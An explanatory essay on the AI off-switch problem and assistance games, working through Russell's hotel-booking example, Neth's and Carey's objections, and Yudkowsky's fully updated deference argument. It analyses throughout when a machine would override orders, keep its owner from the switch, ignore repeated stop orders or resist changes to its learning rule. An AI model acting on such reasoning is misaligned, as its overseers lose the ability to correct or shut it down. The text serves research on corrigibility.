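In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a personal assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. It believes that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds an assistant that is more confident the booking is worthwhile, with a range from −10 to 90.

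| | Range −40 to 60 | Range −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she wants the hotel | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average utility if she wants it | 30 | 45 |
| Average utility if she doesn't | −20 | −5 |
| Expected utility of booking | 10 | 40 |
| Expected utility of waiting | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |

The assistant asks in both cases, but confidence reduces the advantage of asking from 8 to 0.5. Even a small factor omitted from the model could therefore change the decision. For example, if the burden on the owner of reading and answering the message exceeds 0.5, the confident assistant would do better to book without asking.

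### Deference as a way of getting information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of it in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Suppose an agent can either choose an act now, or first learn the result e of a free experiment and then choose. Good's theorem is that

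Σ P(e) × max EU(act | e) ≥ max EU(act)

The left side is the expected utility of learning and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing the best act now. The inequality holds because the act that is best now will still be available later, so an agent could ignore the experiment, take that act, and do exactly as well as before. It does better if some result would lead it to a better act. The cook that asked its guest about chilli gained 3.2 this way.

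In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the experiment, and it gives the machine excellent evidence about U. The machine defers to her because acting on that evidence has the highest expected utility. Its deference is therefore instrumental, a means of serving her utility.

Horkheimer's democracy example is similar, since people have reason to keep an instrument only while nothing else works better. The comparison is imperfect because the powerful groups in his example act in their own interest, while this machine serves the person it might overrule.

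A friend booking the trip might defer for a different reason, because he thinks the choice of hotel is the traveller's to make, even when he is sure she is choosing badly. In Weber's terms, his deference is value-rational, and nothing in the off-switch game corresponds to it. A person who only wants the switch to work may not care why the machine defers. The machine behaves as the friend does while her decisions are reliable, but the two behave differently once the machine has grounds to think she is mistaken.

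A machine that defers to people for information could also get that information elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game. They write that a machine with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide. Critics have developed a related objection, called fully updated deference, that a machine stops deferring once it expects to learn nothing more from people.

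### Machines that would rather not know

Good's theorem has its own conditions. One is that the experiment must not change the thing it tests. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. A machine could cause a similar problem if asking its owner about a hotel changed what she wanted. Neth mentions this complication but sets it aside.

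The agent must also be certain that it will respond to the evidence properly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain, making him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The prisoner has good reason to refuse the experiment.

Neth thinks that advanced machines may be in a milder version of the prisoner's position. No known method can perform exact Bayesian updating efficiently for large problems, so real machines will at best approximate it. A sophisticated machine would also know that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong. Neth points out that if an expected-utility maximizer has any nonzero probability of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. This result does not show how often such situations arise.

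Other machines might avoid information because they don't maximize expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, as many cautious people do. In a simple version, the score of a gamble with two outcomes is the value of the worse outcome plus a fraction of the difference between them. That fraction is the square of the probability of the better outcome.

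Suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.97 and −1 otherwise. The human always rejects a bad plan, and there is a 1% chance that the plan is good and she rejects it by mistake. She therefore rejects it 4% of the time, and one rejection in four is a mistake. The machine is risk-averse, so it squares the probability of the better outcome when it scores an option. Acting at once scores −1 + 0.97² × 11, or about 9.35. If the machine asked and she rejected the plan, carrying on would score −1 + 0.25² × 11, or about −0.31, so it would stop and get 0. Asking therefore gives a 96% chance of 10 and a 4% chance of 0, which scores 0.96² × 10, or about 9.22. The machine goes ahead without asking because asking risks a mistaken rejection.

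Designers could respond by not building risk-averse machines. Neth grants that this is reasonable but thinks it has a drawback, because many people are risk-averse themselves and may want a machine that acts for them to be cautious too.

### People who make mistakes

The proof that waiting is best assumes a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped this assumption later in the same paper, using the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

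They represented less extreme errors by Boltzmann rationality, a human model in which people choose better options more often, but not always. The human allows a plan worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, she lets through a plan that would cost her 10 about 27% of the time, but one that would cost her 40 only about 2% of the time.

Suppose the hotel guest errs in this way. For the less confident assistant, the value of waiting falls from 18 to about 16.5, still far above the 10 it expects from booking. For the confident assistant, it falls from 40.5 to about 39.5, just below the 40 it expects from booking, so it books without asking. The guest is equally reliable in both cases and the range of possible utilities is equally wide, so the assistants act differently only because they disagree about where that range lies.

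Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × P(she overrules the machine's best guess)

R is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow a plan as the plan's utility rises, so it roughly measures how rational she is. The machine has more reason to wait for her decision when it is more uncertain about the plan's utility and when she is more rational. It has less reason to wait when it expects the plan to be very good or very bad.

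A machine that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for the human's decision, and loses something whenever she errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves the same point in a different formulation, where the human signals her preferences and the machine estimates her utilities from the signal. If she isn't fully rational, the machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

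In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the machine more uncertain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value to its user. Value was highest when the machine was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty reduced the machine's value more when it had more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain machine often proposes the wrong one.

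### How unreliable is too unreliable?

Neth's main objection needs only a small chance of a misleading answer. The machine might mishear. The owner might be lying, deceiving herself, or answering strategically. Suppose that her answer is wrong with probability e, whether or not she wants the hotel. For the confident assistant, waiting now has two parts. With probability 0.9 × (1 − e) she wants the hotel and approves it, which is worth 45 on average. With probability 0.1 × e she doesn't want it but approves it anyway, which is worth −5. The total is

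0.9(1 − e) × 45 − 0.1e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

Booking is worth 40, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If her answers mislead more often than that, the assistant should book without asking.

For Russell's original assistant, the same calculation gives an expected value of 18 − 26e for asking and 10 for acting, so it asks if her answers mislead it less than about 31% of the time. In general, let G be the probability that a plan is good times its average benefit, and L the probability that it is bad times its average loss. A machine that favours the plan will ask only if e is below L / (G + L). L shrinks towards zero as the machine becomes more confident that the plan is good, so for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident machine will act without asking.

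Designers can't easily fix this by making the machine ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Neth argues that a machine that naive about people would do badly at many tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, and that nobody is likely to deploy it for anything important.

The objection is consistent with Good's theorem, because a machine that defers has to follow the answer it hears, while one that only learns from the answer can still do either thing. If the owner's answers mislead 2% of the time and she rejects the hotel, the confident assistant still sees about a 16% chance that she would like it. She would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8. The assistant is willing to hear her answer, but it will book either way. Neth calls this incentive to listen "cold comfort".

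### Should a machine obey someone who is wrong?

An obvious reply is that if the owner's "no" is probably a mistake, a good assistant would book the hotel, and one that always obeyed her would serve her worse. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, makes this argument precise. Its example is a self-driving car, which should hand over control to an owner who thinks the car is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

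In a model by Milli and colleagues, the human gives an order in every round, and the machine may follow it or do something else. The machine infers what she wants from all her orders so far and picks the best action given that inference. They prove that always obeying is the best policy only if she always gives the best order. Otherwise, a machine with the right model of her does better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the machine became less obedient as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were the best ones. The more error-prone she was, the more she eventually gained from its disobedience, though her errors also slowed the machine's learning.

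This is a good argument against blind obedience, and Neth accepts that an assistant that overrules its owner may be acting rationally given its own beliefs. But Neth replies that everything then depends on the machine's prior. Its disobedience will look reasonable to an outside observer if the prior is reasonable, but it can look terrible if the prior is strange. Russell proposed uncertain machines because people can't write down a correct reward function, and a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard to write down.

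Even when the stakes are high, whether a machine waits for approval depends on how likely it thinks disaster is and how often people's answers are wrong. Suppose a plan brings a benefit of 45 unless it goes badly wrong, in which case it causes a loss of 1,000. A machine that puts the chance of disaster at 1% will wait for approval as long as people's answers are wrong less than about 18% of the time. If it puts the chance at 0.01%, it will wait only if they are wrong less than about 0.2% of the time. The first machine is cautious about a plan that calls for caution, but the second may have underestimated the risk and, as a result, ignore the people who could correct it.

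Russell gives the example of an irreversible remedy for climate change that turns the sky orange. Neth uses it to show what is at stake if a machine is confident enough in the remedy, and doubtful enough of people's answers, to apply it without asking.

### Machines with the wrong model

In 2017, soon after the off-switch paper appeared, Milli and colleagues studied a machine with a mistaken model, one that leaves out some of the features a person cares about, as a holiday planner might overlook noise. In their simulations, this machine was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A machine that considered all the relevant features and some irrelevant ones was more obedient, and still did better than one that always obeyed. They concluded that designers should err toward including too many features rather than too few.

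They also proposed a way for the machine to detect that its list of features is missing something. If the list is right, a machine that estimates her preferences from a single order should nearly always choose the action she ordered. The machine therefore obeys at first, for ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often its choice matches the order. If the agreement is poor, it keeps obeying from then on.

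Carey (2017) replied in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the check works only if the rest of the machine's model is sound. Suppose the machine can't distinguish between two actions, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one. It sees the human repeatedly choose what looks like a single action, predicts her choices perfectly, and ends the trial period confident that it understands her. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will ignore every later order to shut down.

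Carey's main example involves a programming error. A risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is always worth 1. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error in the machine's reward function makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A machine with this error is still uncertain which of the two cases it is in, but it rates the risky plan higher in both. An order to shut down therefore gives it no reason to stop, and it carries out the plan anyway. The disaster happens 5% of the time and lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than she can gain from all the other cases together.

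This faulty machine satisfies Russell's second principle in a sense, because it is uncertain about the human's preferences. But it treats the formula that turns those preferences into rewards as certain, and the formula is wrong. The earlier theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the machine's posterior is correct. Carey observes that people most need an off switch when other precautions have failed, which is when that assumption is least reliable.

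Carey also considered a machine hard-coded to obey every shutdown command. The human can then order the safe plan and shut down any machine that starts on the risky one, a strategy worth 0.9 to her on average. But the faulty machine will prevent her from giving the command if it can. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that the machine has no incentive to remove or evade.

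*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether disobedience of this kind is desirable, as Milli and colleagues thought, or a flaw, as Carey did. The two positions are compatible, because Milli and colleagues showed that disobedience helps if the model is right, while Carey showed how much harm it can do if the model is wrong. They even gave similar advice, since Milli and colleagues wanted machines to err on the side of obedience for the time being.

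Carey and Everitt wrote in *Human Control* (2023) that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's 2026 result works for a machine with a bad prior in some games, but only if the human is perfectly rational.

### What the machine knows and the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, which Russell also co-wrote, Garber, Subramani and colleagues gave the machine some private information and found that it may then avoid shutdown even when it shares the human's goals exactly and she is perfectly rational.

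In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes a program that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the program, drop it, or wait for her decision, but it can't send her any other message. These are the payoffs from running the program:

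| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. If she has version 1.0, running the program is worth 3 or −5 with equal chance, an average of −1, so she stops it and gets 0. If she has version 2.0, the average is 2, so she allows it. Her overall expected value is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

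The pair can do better if the assistant runs the old-version program immediately and waits only when it has the new-version program. Running the old-version program yields 3 or −1, an average of 1. When the assistant waits, she can infer that it has the new-version program, so she stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, which yields 0 or 5, an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does better.

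Under this arrangement, the assistant takes away her chance to stop the old-version program, even though she would want to stop it if she were running version 2.0. It does this for her benefit, because if it always waited, she could not infer from its waiting which program it had written and would have to decide without knowing.

If the assistant could tell her which program it had written, she would decide correctly every time, and always waiting would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine can always defer without making the human worse off if it can tell her everything it has observed. But they also found games in which a machine deferred less when it had a slightly larger set of possible messages, and others in which it deferred less when the human was better informed. In each case, the extra information made possible a better joint plan that required the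 machine to act alone more often.

Garber and colleagues argue that a machine that avoids shutdown only when this serves the human best can still be a concern, because the payoffs in a model may not capture everything she cares about. She might value being asked, for instance, and the payoff table has no entry for that. Adding one would make the machine ask more often, but only because asking would then score higher.

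### Decisions that people can't follow

In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a more basic doubt about asking people. Even if a very advanced AI wanted to know how people felt about its decisions, they might understand too little of what was going on to give useful feedback. He compares this to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view on whether to have dinner before going to the park, but it has never been abroad, and even after the move it won't know what the other option was. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, whether or not it would follow them.

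In the off-switch game, a person who can't follow the plan is like the lightning, because her decision doesn't depend on what the plan is worth. If her answer is no better than a coin toss, e is one half, and waiting is worth only 5 to Russell's original assistant, while booking is worth 10. So an uncertain machine would lose its reason to defer once people could no longer check its plans. Making the machine more uncertain wouldn't help, since her answer would still carry no information.

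The comparison with the dog may be too pessimistic. Nobody can explain Turkey to a dog, but a machine could explain a good deal to a person, or break a plan into parts she can judge. Patients can give meaningful consent to operations they couldn't perform because they are told about the risks and likely results. But a person who relies on the machine's explanation is partly trusting the machine's own model, and if that model is wrong, the explanation will probably be wrong in the same places.

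### A dilemma for provable guarantees

Russell regards the off-switch result as an important step towards provably beneficial AI. Neth thinks that anyone seeking such a proof faces a dilemma. With strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences and a machine that is certain to update correctly, one can prove that the machine always defers, but real machines may not meet those assumptions. Weaker assumptions would cover more machines, but they don't support the proof. There may be assumptions in between that are both realistic and useful, but Neth doubts that anyone knows enough about future machines to find them.

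A defender could make the weaker claim that uncertain machines will nearly always defer. Neth replies that one failure could be catastrophic if the machine did something irreversible, and that nobody has shown failures to be rare, since people often give misleading signals about their preferences. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference, but it is a real improvement over a fixed objective, which gives a machine a standing reason to disable its off switch. An uncertain machine has such a reason only in some circumstances.

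Some researchers try to escape the dilemma by dropping the assumption that the machine maximizes. They would give it incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, so that it has no preference between being switched off and staying on.

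## Does uncertainty replace maximization or only postpone it?

A machine playing an assistance game is uncertain about human preferences, but it still maximizes expected utility from start to finish. Once it has learned all it can, it behaves exactly like a machine with one fixed utility function. Both sides of the debate accept this, but they disagree about whether it is dangerous, and in particular about what happens if the machine learns the wrong thing.

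### A machine with nothing left to learn

Suppose a machine looks after a field for its owner. It has several candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and so on, any of which might describe what she wants, and it gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. No more evidence about her wishes will arrive, so each outcome of an action is equally likely whichever candidate is true. The expected utility of an action is then

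EU(action) = Σᵢ pᵢ × [ Σ P(outcome | action) × Uᵢ(outcome) ]

The machine can do this sum in any order. If it averages the candidates first, it gets

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × Ū(outcome), where Ū(outcome) = Σᵢ pᵢ × Uᵢ(outcome)

Ū is an ordinary utility function, with one number for each outcome. A machine that had only Ū would rank actions in the same order as the uncertain machine. The uncertain machine still has its list of probabilities, but nobody could tell that from its actions.

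For example, the owner is equally likely to want a wildflower meadow or a football pitch. The machine could make one of these, or it could sow a plain lawn, which would do for both purposes but isn't ideal for either.

| | She wants a meadow | She wants a pitch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pitch | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Lawn | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The machine sows the lawn, although it is certain that she would prefer something else. A sensible gardener might do the same. But the machine is acting on a utility function that ranks the lawn highest, and neither of the candidate functions does.

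The machine in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' office example was in this position in the second round, when it acted on its average estimate of a paperclip's worth.

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander published an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell again granted the point, but added that in the general case the machine will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

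### Caution as a way of maximizing

While the machine can still learn, it chooses between plans, and a plan can prescribe different actions for different evidence. If π is a plan and e is the evidence the machine might see while following it, the machine picks the plan with the highest value of

V(π) = Σᵢ pᵢ × [ Σₑ P(e | i, π) × Uᵢ(result of π after e) ]

The machine can no longer reduce the candidate preferences to a single average, because a good plan produces a pitch or a meadow depending on which the person wants. But the machine still looks for the plan with the highest probability-weighted score.

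The machine's caution still comes from maximizing expected reward. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that must start work before it knows its reward function and can learn nothing about that function until it is revealed later. The best policy balances expected reward against the ability to pursue a range of possible reward functions later. A machine following this policy while working in a field wouldn't dig up an old hedge in the first week, because the owner might turn out to want it. This could look like respect for the hedge, but the machine is keeping its options open. Once the owner has said what she wants, it has no reason to keep other options open, and it will remove the hedge if she doesn't want it.

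AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues, places different blocks as it gets better at predicting which house the user wants, but it still searches for the highest score.

So uncertainty doesn't postpone the maximizing, which begins on the first day. It postpones the time when the machine settles on a single target.

### Averaging needs a common scale

Multiplying every number in a utility function by ten doesn't change the personal preferences it represents, so the scale doesn't matter when there is only one function. But when several candidate functions are averaged, multiplying one of them by ten gives it ten times the influence.

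Suppose the machine could fell an old oak in the field to make ten parking spaces. It considers two hypotheses equally likely: that the owner values the oak as much as one parking space, or as much as 1,000. What it should do depends on the unit:

- If a parking space is worth 1 under both hypotheses, the oak is worth 1 or 1,000, an average of 500.5. Ten spaces are worth 10, so the machine keeps the oak.
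- If the oak is worth 1 under both hypotheses, a parking space is worth 1 or 0.001, an average of about 0.5. Ten spaces are worth about 5, so the machine fells the oak.
- If the better option scores 1 and the worse option 0 under each hypothesis, the two options tie.

The machine has the same beliefs about the owner in all three calculations. Observing more of her choices couldn't show which unit is right, because changing the unit doesn't change what either hypothesis predicts she will do.

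The same problem arises when a person is unsure which moral theory is true. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives the example of someone who is unsure whether to care about average or total welfare and can create either one person with a welfare of 10 or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. Average welfare favors the single person, 10 to 1, and total welfare favors the thousand, 1,000 to 10. If she averages these numbers, weighted by the probability of each view, she will create the thousand even if she thinks there is only a 1% chance that total welfare is what matters, because the numbers on that view are so much larger.

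Researchers have looked for a principled way to fix the scale. *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, which describes joint work with the philosophers Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Will MacAskill, lists conditions that a reasonable method should meet and notes that many methods meet the basic ones. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), however, cautions that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, may have no common scale. It proposes averaging only comparable theories.

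The problem looks milder when all the hypotheses describe one person. Designers could use money as the unit by asking the owner how much she would pay to save the oak. That works if a pound is worth the same to her under every hypothesis, which the designers would have to assume. It also makes money the common denominator, as Horkheimer complained, though he wasn't thinking of this calculation.

In an assistance game, the designers choose a common scale for the candidate preferences when they write the reward function. In the office example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, so the two are always worth 1 together. If a staple were worth 1 under every candidate, the average value of a paperclip under the machine's starting beliefs would be infinite, because a paperclip is worth enormously more than a staple when θ is close to 1. Without further evidence, the machine would then make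 only paperclips, whereas it would make only staples if a paperclip were always worth 1.

The objection that instrumental reason puts unlike things on one scale applies twice to a machine that is uncertain about its owner's preferences. Each candidate utility function puts oaks and parking spaces on one scale, and then someone has to choose a common unit for comparing the candidates. One defence of a utility function is that it only records a ranking the owner already has. That defence doesn't cover the common unit, because her ranking gives no way to weigh what she wants against what she might have wanted.

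### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky raises a safety objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. He argues that a machine that expects to maximize on its own one day already has a reason to resist people.

In a simple version of the argument, the owner of the field wants a meadow, a pitch or an orchard, and the machine considers each equally likely. Getting what she wants is worth 1 to her and anything else is worth 0. The machine believes that she knows what she wants and would do a passable job of it herself. It has three options:

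| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Act now on one guess | 1/3 |
| Let her switch it off and take over | 0.6 |
| Keep running, learn what she wants, then act | 0.9 |

Learning takes time and effort, which is why the last plan scores 0.9 and not 1.

If the machine could only guess or hand over, it would hand over. Suppose it starts sowing wildflowers and she runs for the switch. It can now rule out the meadow, so its best guess has a 0.5 chance of being right, which is less than the 0.6 for handing over. Arbital accepts this part of the case for uncertainty, and also that the machine may defer even if it thinks people are worse at the job. But the machine can also keep her away from the switch, find out what she wants and then do it. That option has the highest expected utility, so the machine prefers to keep running.

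Designers can't easily remove this option by making her wishes impossible to learn. Handing over the field is worth 0.6 only because what she does with it depends on what she wants, so a machine that watches her can learn this. If her behaviour revealed nothing about her wishes, the machine would have no reason to leave the field to her.

Yudkowsky told Russell that the machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. The machine can also predict that this will happen. If it expects to eventually know enough to act alone, it already has a reason to protect itself until then.

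The figure of 0.6 may be too low, though, because it assumes that the owner would carry on without help. She would more likely repair the machine and start it again. If that were worth 0.95, the machine should let her switch it off. This makes cooperation more plausible than the original argument suggests. But to cooperate, the machine has to expect the repaired version to do better by the machine's current standard, and she may want to repair that standard.

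### Russell's reply

Russell answered that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action, so the reasoning of the off-switch game applies, and the machine should propose it and let the human decide. He said people might object even to observing, for example because the machine was using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. He asked what the problem would be if observing were guaranteed to be harmless.

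Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that keeping the machine running does harm that the owner can see and the machine can't, such as draining a well. If it does cause such harm, keeping it running is worth −2.

| | Harmless (0.8) | Harmful (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on regardless | 0.9 | −2 | 0.32 |
| Switch off at once | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Propose to run on and allow a veto | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 |

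Continuing without asking is now the worst of the three options, and asking is the best. If the probability of harm is h, a veto adds 2.6 × h, which is h times the difference between −2 and 0.6. A veto is therefore worth having if there is any chance of visible harm, and makes no difference otherwise.

That assumes the owner never makes a mistake. If she does, the off-switch game's limits on deference apply again. When the chance of harm is 0.2, asking is still the best plan as long as she answers wrongly less than about 32% of the time. When the chance is 0.001, that threshold falls to about 0.9%, above which the machine does better to ignore her.

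Russell's reply works within these limits. Yudkowsky's original case leaves out the possibility that continuing to run is harmful. Adding a realistic chance of harm gives the machine a reason to put even its learning under the owner's control. But the machine calculates that chance itself, using its own candidates.

### When the truth is missing from the prior

Suppose the owner wants none of the three things. She likes the field rough, so leaving it alone is worth 1 to her and any development is worth 0. The machine's prior gives this possibility zero probability, and staying on to learn more is harmless under all three possibilities it does consider.

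The machine therefore puts the chance of harm at 0, and a veto has no value to it. The owner tells it to stop anyway. Under each of its three candidates, she would say this only by mistake, perhaps 2% of the time. Since the 2% is the same for all three, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities at one third each. The machine takes the order for an unlikely mistake and carries on, expecting to achieve 0.9 when the true figure is 0. If she repeats the order, it carries on again for the same reason.

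She can't easily correct the list of candidates either. Arbital points out that the same problem arises with the rule by which the machine learns its target. If people try to change that rule, the machine will by default resist, because the new rule would lead it to a target that scores badly by the old one.

In Alexander's more lurid example, people try to build an AI that shares their preferences, but end up with one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and takes only their favourite colour into account. They plead with it to let them switch it off, arguing that it doesn't yet know the colour. It asks them, and once they say red, it no longer needs them.

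Russell thought this misunderstood the proposal. He wrote that the paperclip AI is completely certain of something terrible, which could only happen if someone gave it a prior that people want paperclips in one of three colours, with zero probability on every other utility function. Alexander concluded that Russell and Yudkowsky really disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument holds if this could happen, and otherwise Russell's does.

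### Is the prior to blame?

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, defends Russell's approach by arguing that the original example works only because the machine's candidates leave out the true utility function. Any supporter of the approach, he says, would insist on including it. If it is included and the machine believes a shutdown would be bad for people, then either it is right and they have no reason to want one, or it has made a factual mistake. A more capable machine should make fewer factual mistakes, so on this view the problem ought to shrink as machines improve.

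Even a tiny prior probability can be enough to make the machine stop. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the owner wants the field left alone, and her answers are wrong 2% of the time. Each order to stop is then 49 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false (0.98 / 0.02). The probability of the hypothesis rises to about 5% after one order, 71% after two, and 99% after three. Stopping becomes the better choice at about 23%, so the machine stops after the second order. With a prior of one in a billion it would stop after the sixth, and with a prior of zero it would never stop.

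This calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent. If the machine's model allows for one lasting misunderstanding that affects all her orders, the machine would learn little more from ten orders than from one.

Vendrov says that a suitable prior is easy to describe in the abstract. The Solomonoff prior, for example, gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express, and more to those with shorter programs. He admits that building a machine that reasons with such a prior may be intractable, but he regards this as a separate problem from fully updated deference. He also admits that a very capable machine can hold false beliefs, and that developers under competitive pressure may select machines more for effective action than for accurate belief.

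The dispute moves from the machine's motives to its beliefs. This is progress, but not all of the machine's errors about value are ordinary factual mistakes. Whether it is mistaken about what the owner wants depends partly on the rule it uses to infer her preferences from her behaviour. If that rule is wrong, more observation and intelligence will only help the machine apply it more accurately.

Designers might reserve some probability for "none of these". After enough surprising protests, most of the probability would move there, as it should. But "none of these" has no utilities attached, so the machine can't include it in an average. The designers would have to add a rule for that case, such as stopping, and the machine would follow the rule because they wrote it, not because it had worked out that stopping was best.

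### Square roots and small errors

Critics often say that Russell has only moved the difficulty, because people who no longer have to write down their preferences must instead write down a rule for learning them, and must still get it right the first time. Russell replied by analogy that guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number in your head is hopeless, but it is quite feasible to write an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. Nobody would say that this "just" moves the problem. He wrote that, by that standard, computer science has never made any progress.

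Yudkowsky conceded that learning preferences is progress over coding them by hand, and that a rule for learning them all would almost certainly be simpler than the preferences themselves. But he denied that anyone knows such a rule. He also argued that if people install a wrong rule, the machine is no easier to shut down just because the rule is one for learning.

The analogy with square roots is good but limited, because nobody can test a learned utility function the way anyone can check a square root by squaring it. That check also defines what it means for the square-root algorithm to be correct. The owner can say whether she likes what the machine proposes, which is useful, but her answer is more evidence of the kind the machine has already been interpreting.

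Russell also argued that small errors would be tolerable. Suppose the prior leaves out the true utility function but includes one close enough that a machine maximizing it would give people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. That would probably still be far better than anything they could achieve unaided.

It surely would, but Russell has defined a small error by its consequences, which people can't observe in advance. They can only see that a learned function gives nearly the right numbers for the outcomes they have checked. If the learned function is within ε of the true one for every outcome the machine could bring about, then maximizing it loses at most 2ε of true value. If the two functions are close only for familiar outcomes, there is no such limit, and a powerful maximizer may well choose an unfamiliar one. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024)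 cites earlier research for the claim that slightly misspecified reward functions can have catastrophic results when a machine is assisting people, and gives this as a reason to look for methods that don't infer rewards.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect the error to be small. He thought that even after the machine had made every useful observation, any learning rule people currently know how to state would leave it with an average far from true human values, and that maximizing this average would destroy everything people value. Arbital does describe cases where the error would be harmless, such as when the best achievable outcome is the same under the average as under true human values, or when the machine expects to lose more by fighting people than by giving way.

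Neither man offered evidence about how large the error would be. Yudkowsky's prediction of total loss is a much stronger claim than his argument about shutdown, which requires only an error big enough that people would want to correct it.

### What uncertainty can't get around

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, has taken a position between the two. Many researchers expect it to be very hard to write a procedure that would learn human values correctly even from unlimited data, so they want corrigibility to let people survive getting the procedure wrong. Christiano thinks fully updated deference is a good argument against the specific hope that uncertainty about utility can provide this protection. Once the machine has finished updating, its behavior depends on whether the procedure was right.

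Christiano doesn't conclude that the approach is useless. After discussing it with Russell, he understood Russell to believe that the problem may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science might advance as fast as AI, so people would always have a learning procedure good enough for the machines of the day. Christiano found this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI did much of the cognitive science. He also doubted that a machine would kill everyone out of real uncertainty about what people want, because the wish to stay alive is among the most obvious human preferences.

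The argument seems to show that uncertainty isn't a substitute for learning the right values. It doesn't follow that an uncertain machine will be dangerous soon. In the example of the field, a machine with a decent prior and a lot to learn has good reasons to defer. How long that remains true depends on how quickly it learns and how good the prior is, and nobody has a general way to measure either.

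More recent work has mostly restated the conditions without removing them. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still makes deference depend on well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes an AI that is already trying to optimize a human's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about systems trained by deep learning, and Russell had replied that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly.

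*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) helps to explain why the two sides often argue about different things. It proves that corrigibility and net benefit to people are logically independent. A machine can accept every correction and still do more harm than good, or ignore people's orders and still do them a great deal of good. In the original numbers for the field, where the truth is among the candidates, the owner gets 0.9 from a machine that won't let her switch it off and 0.6 from one that will. Russell's defenders focus on the 0.9, while Yudkowsky focuses on the machine's refusal to be switched off, which would be just as firm if the machine were wrong about the 0.9.

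### Which utility function, or whether there is one

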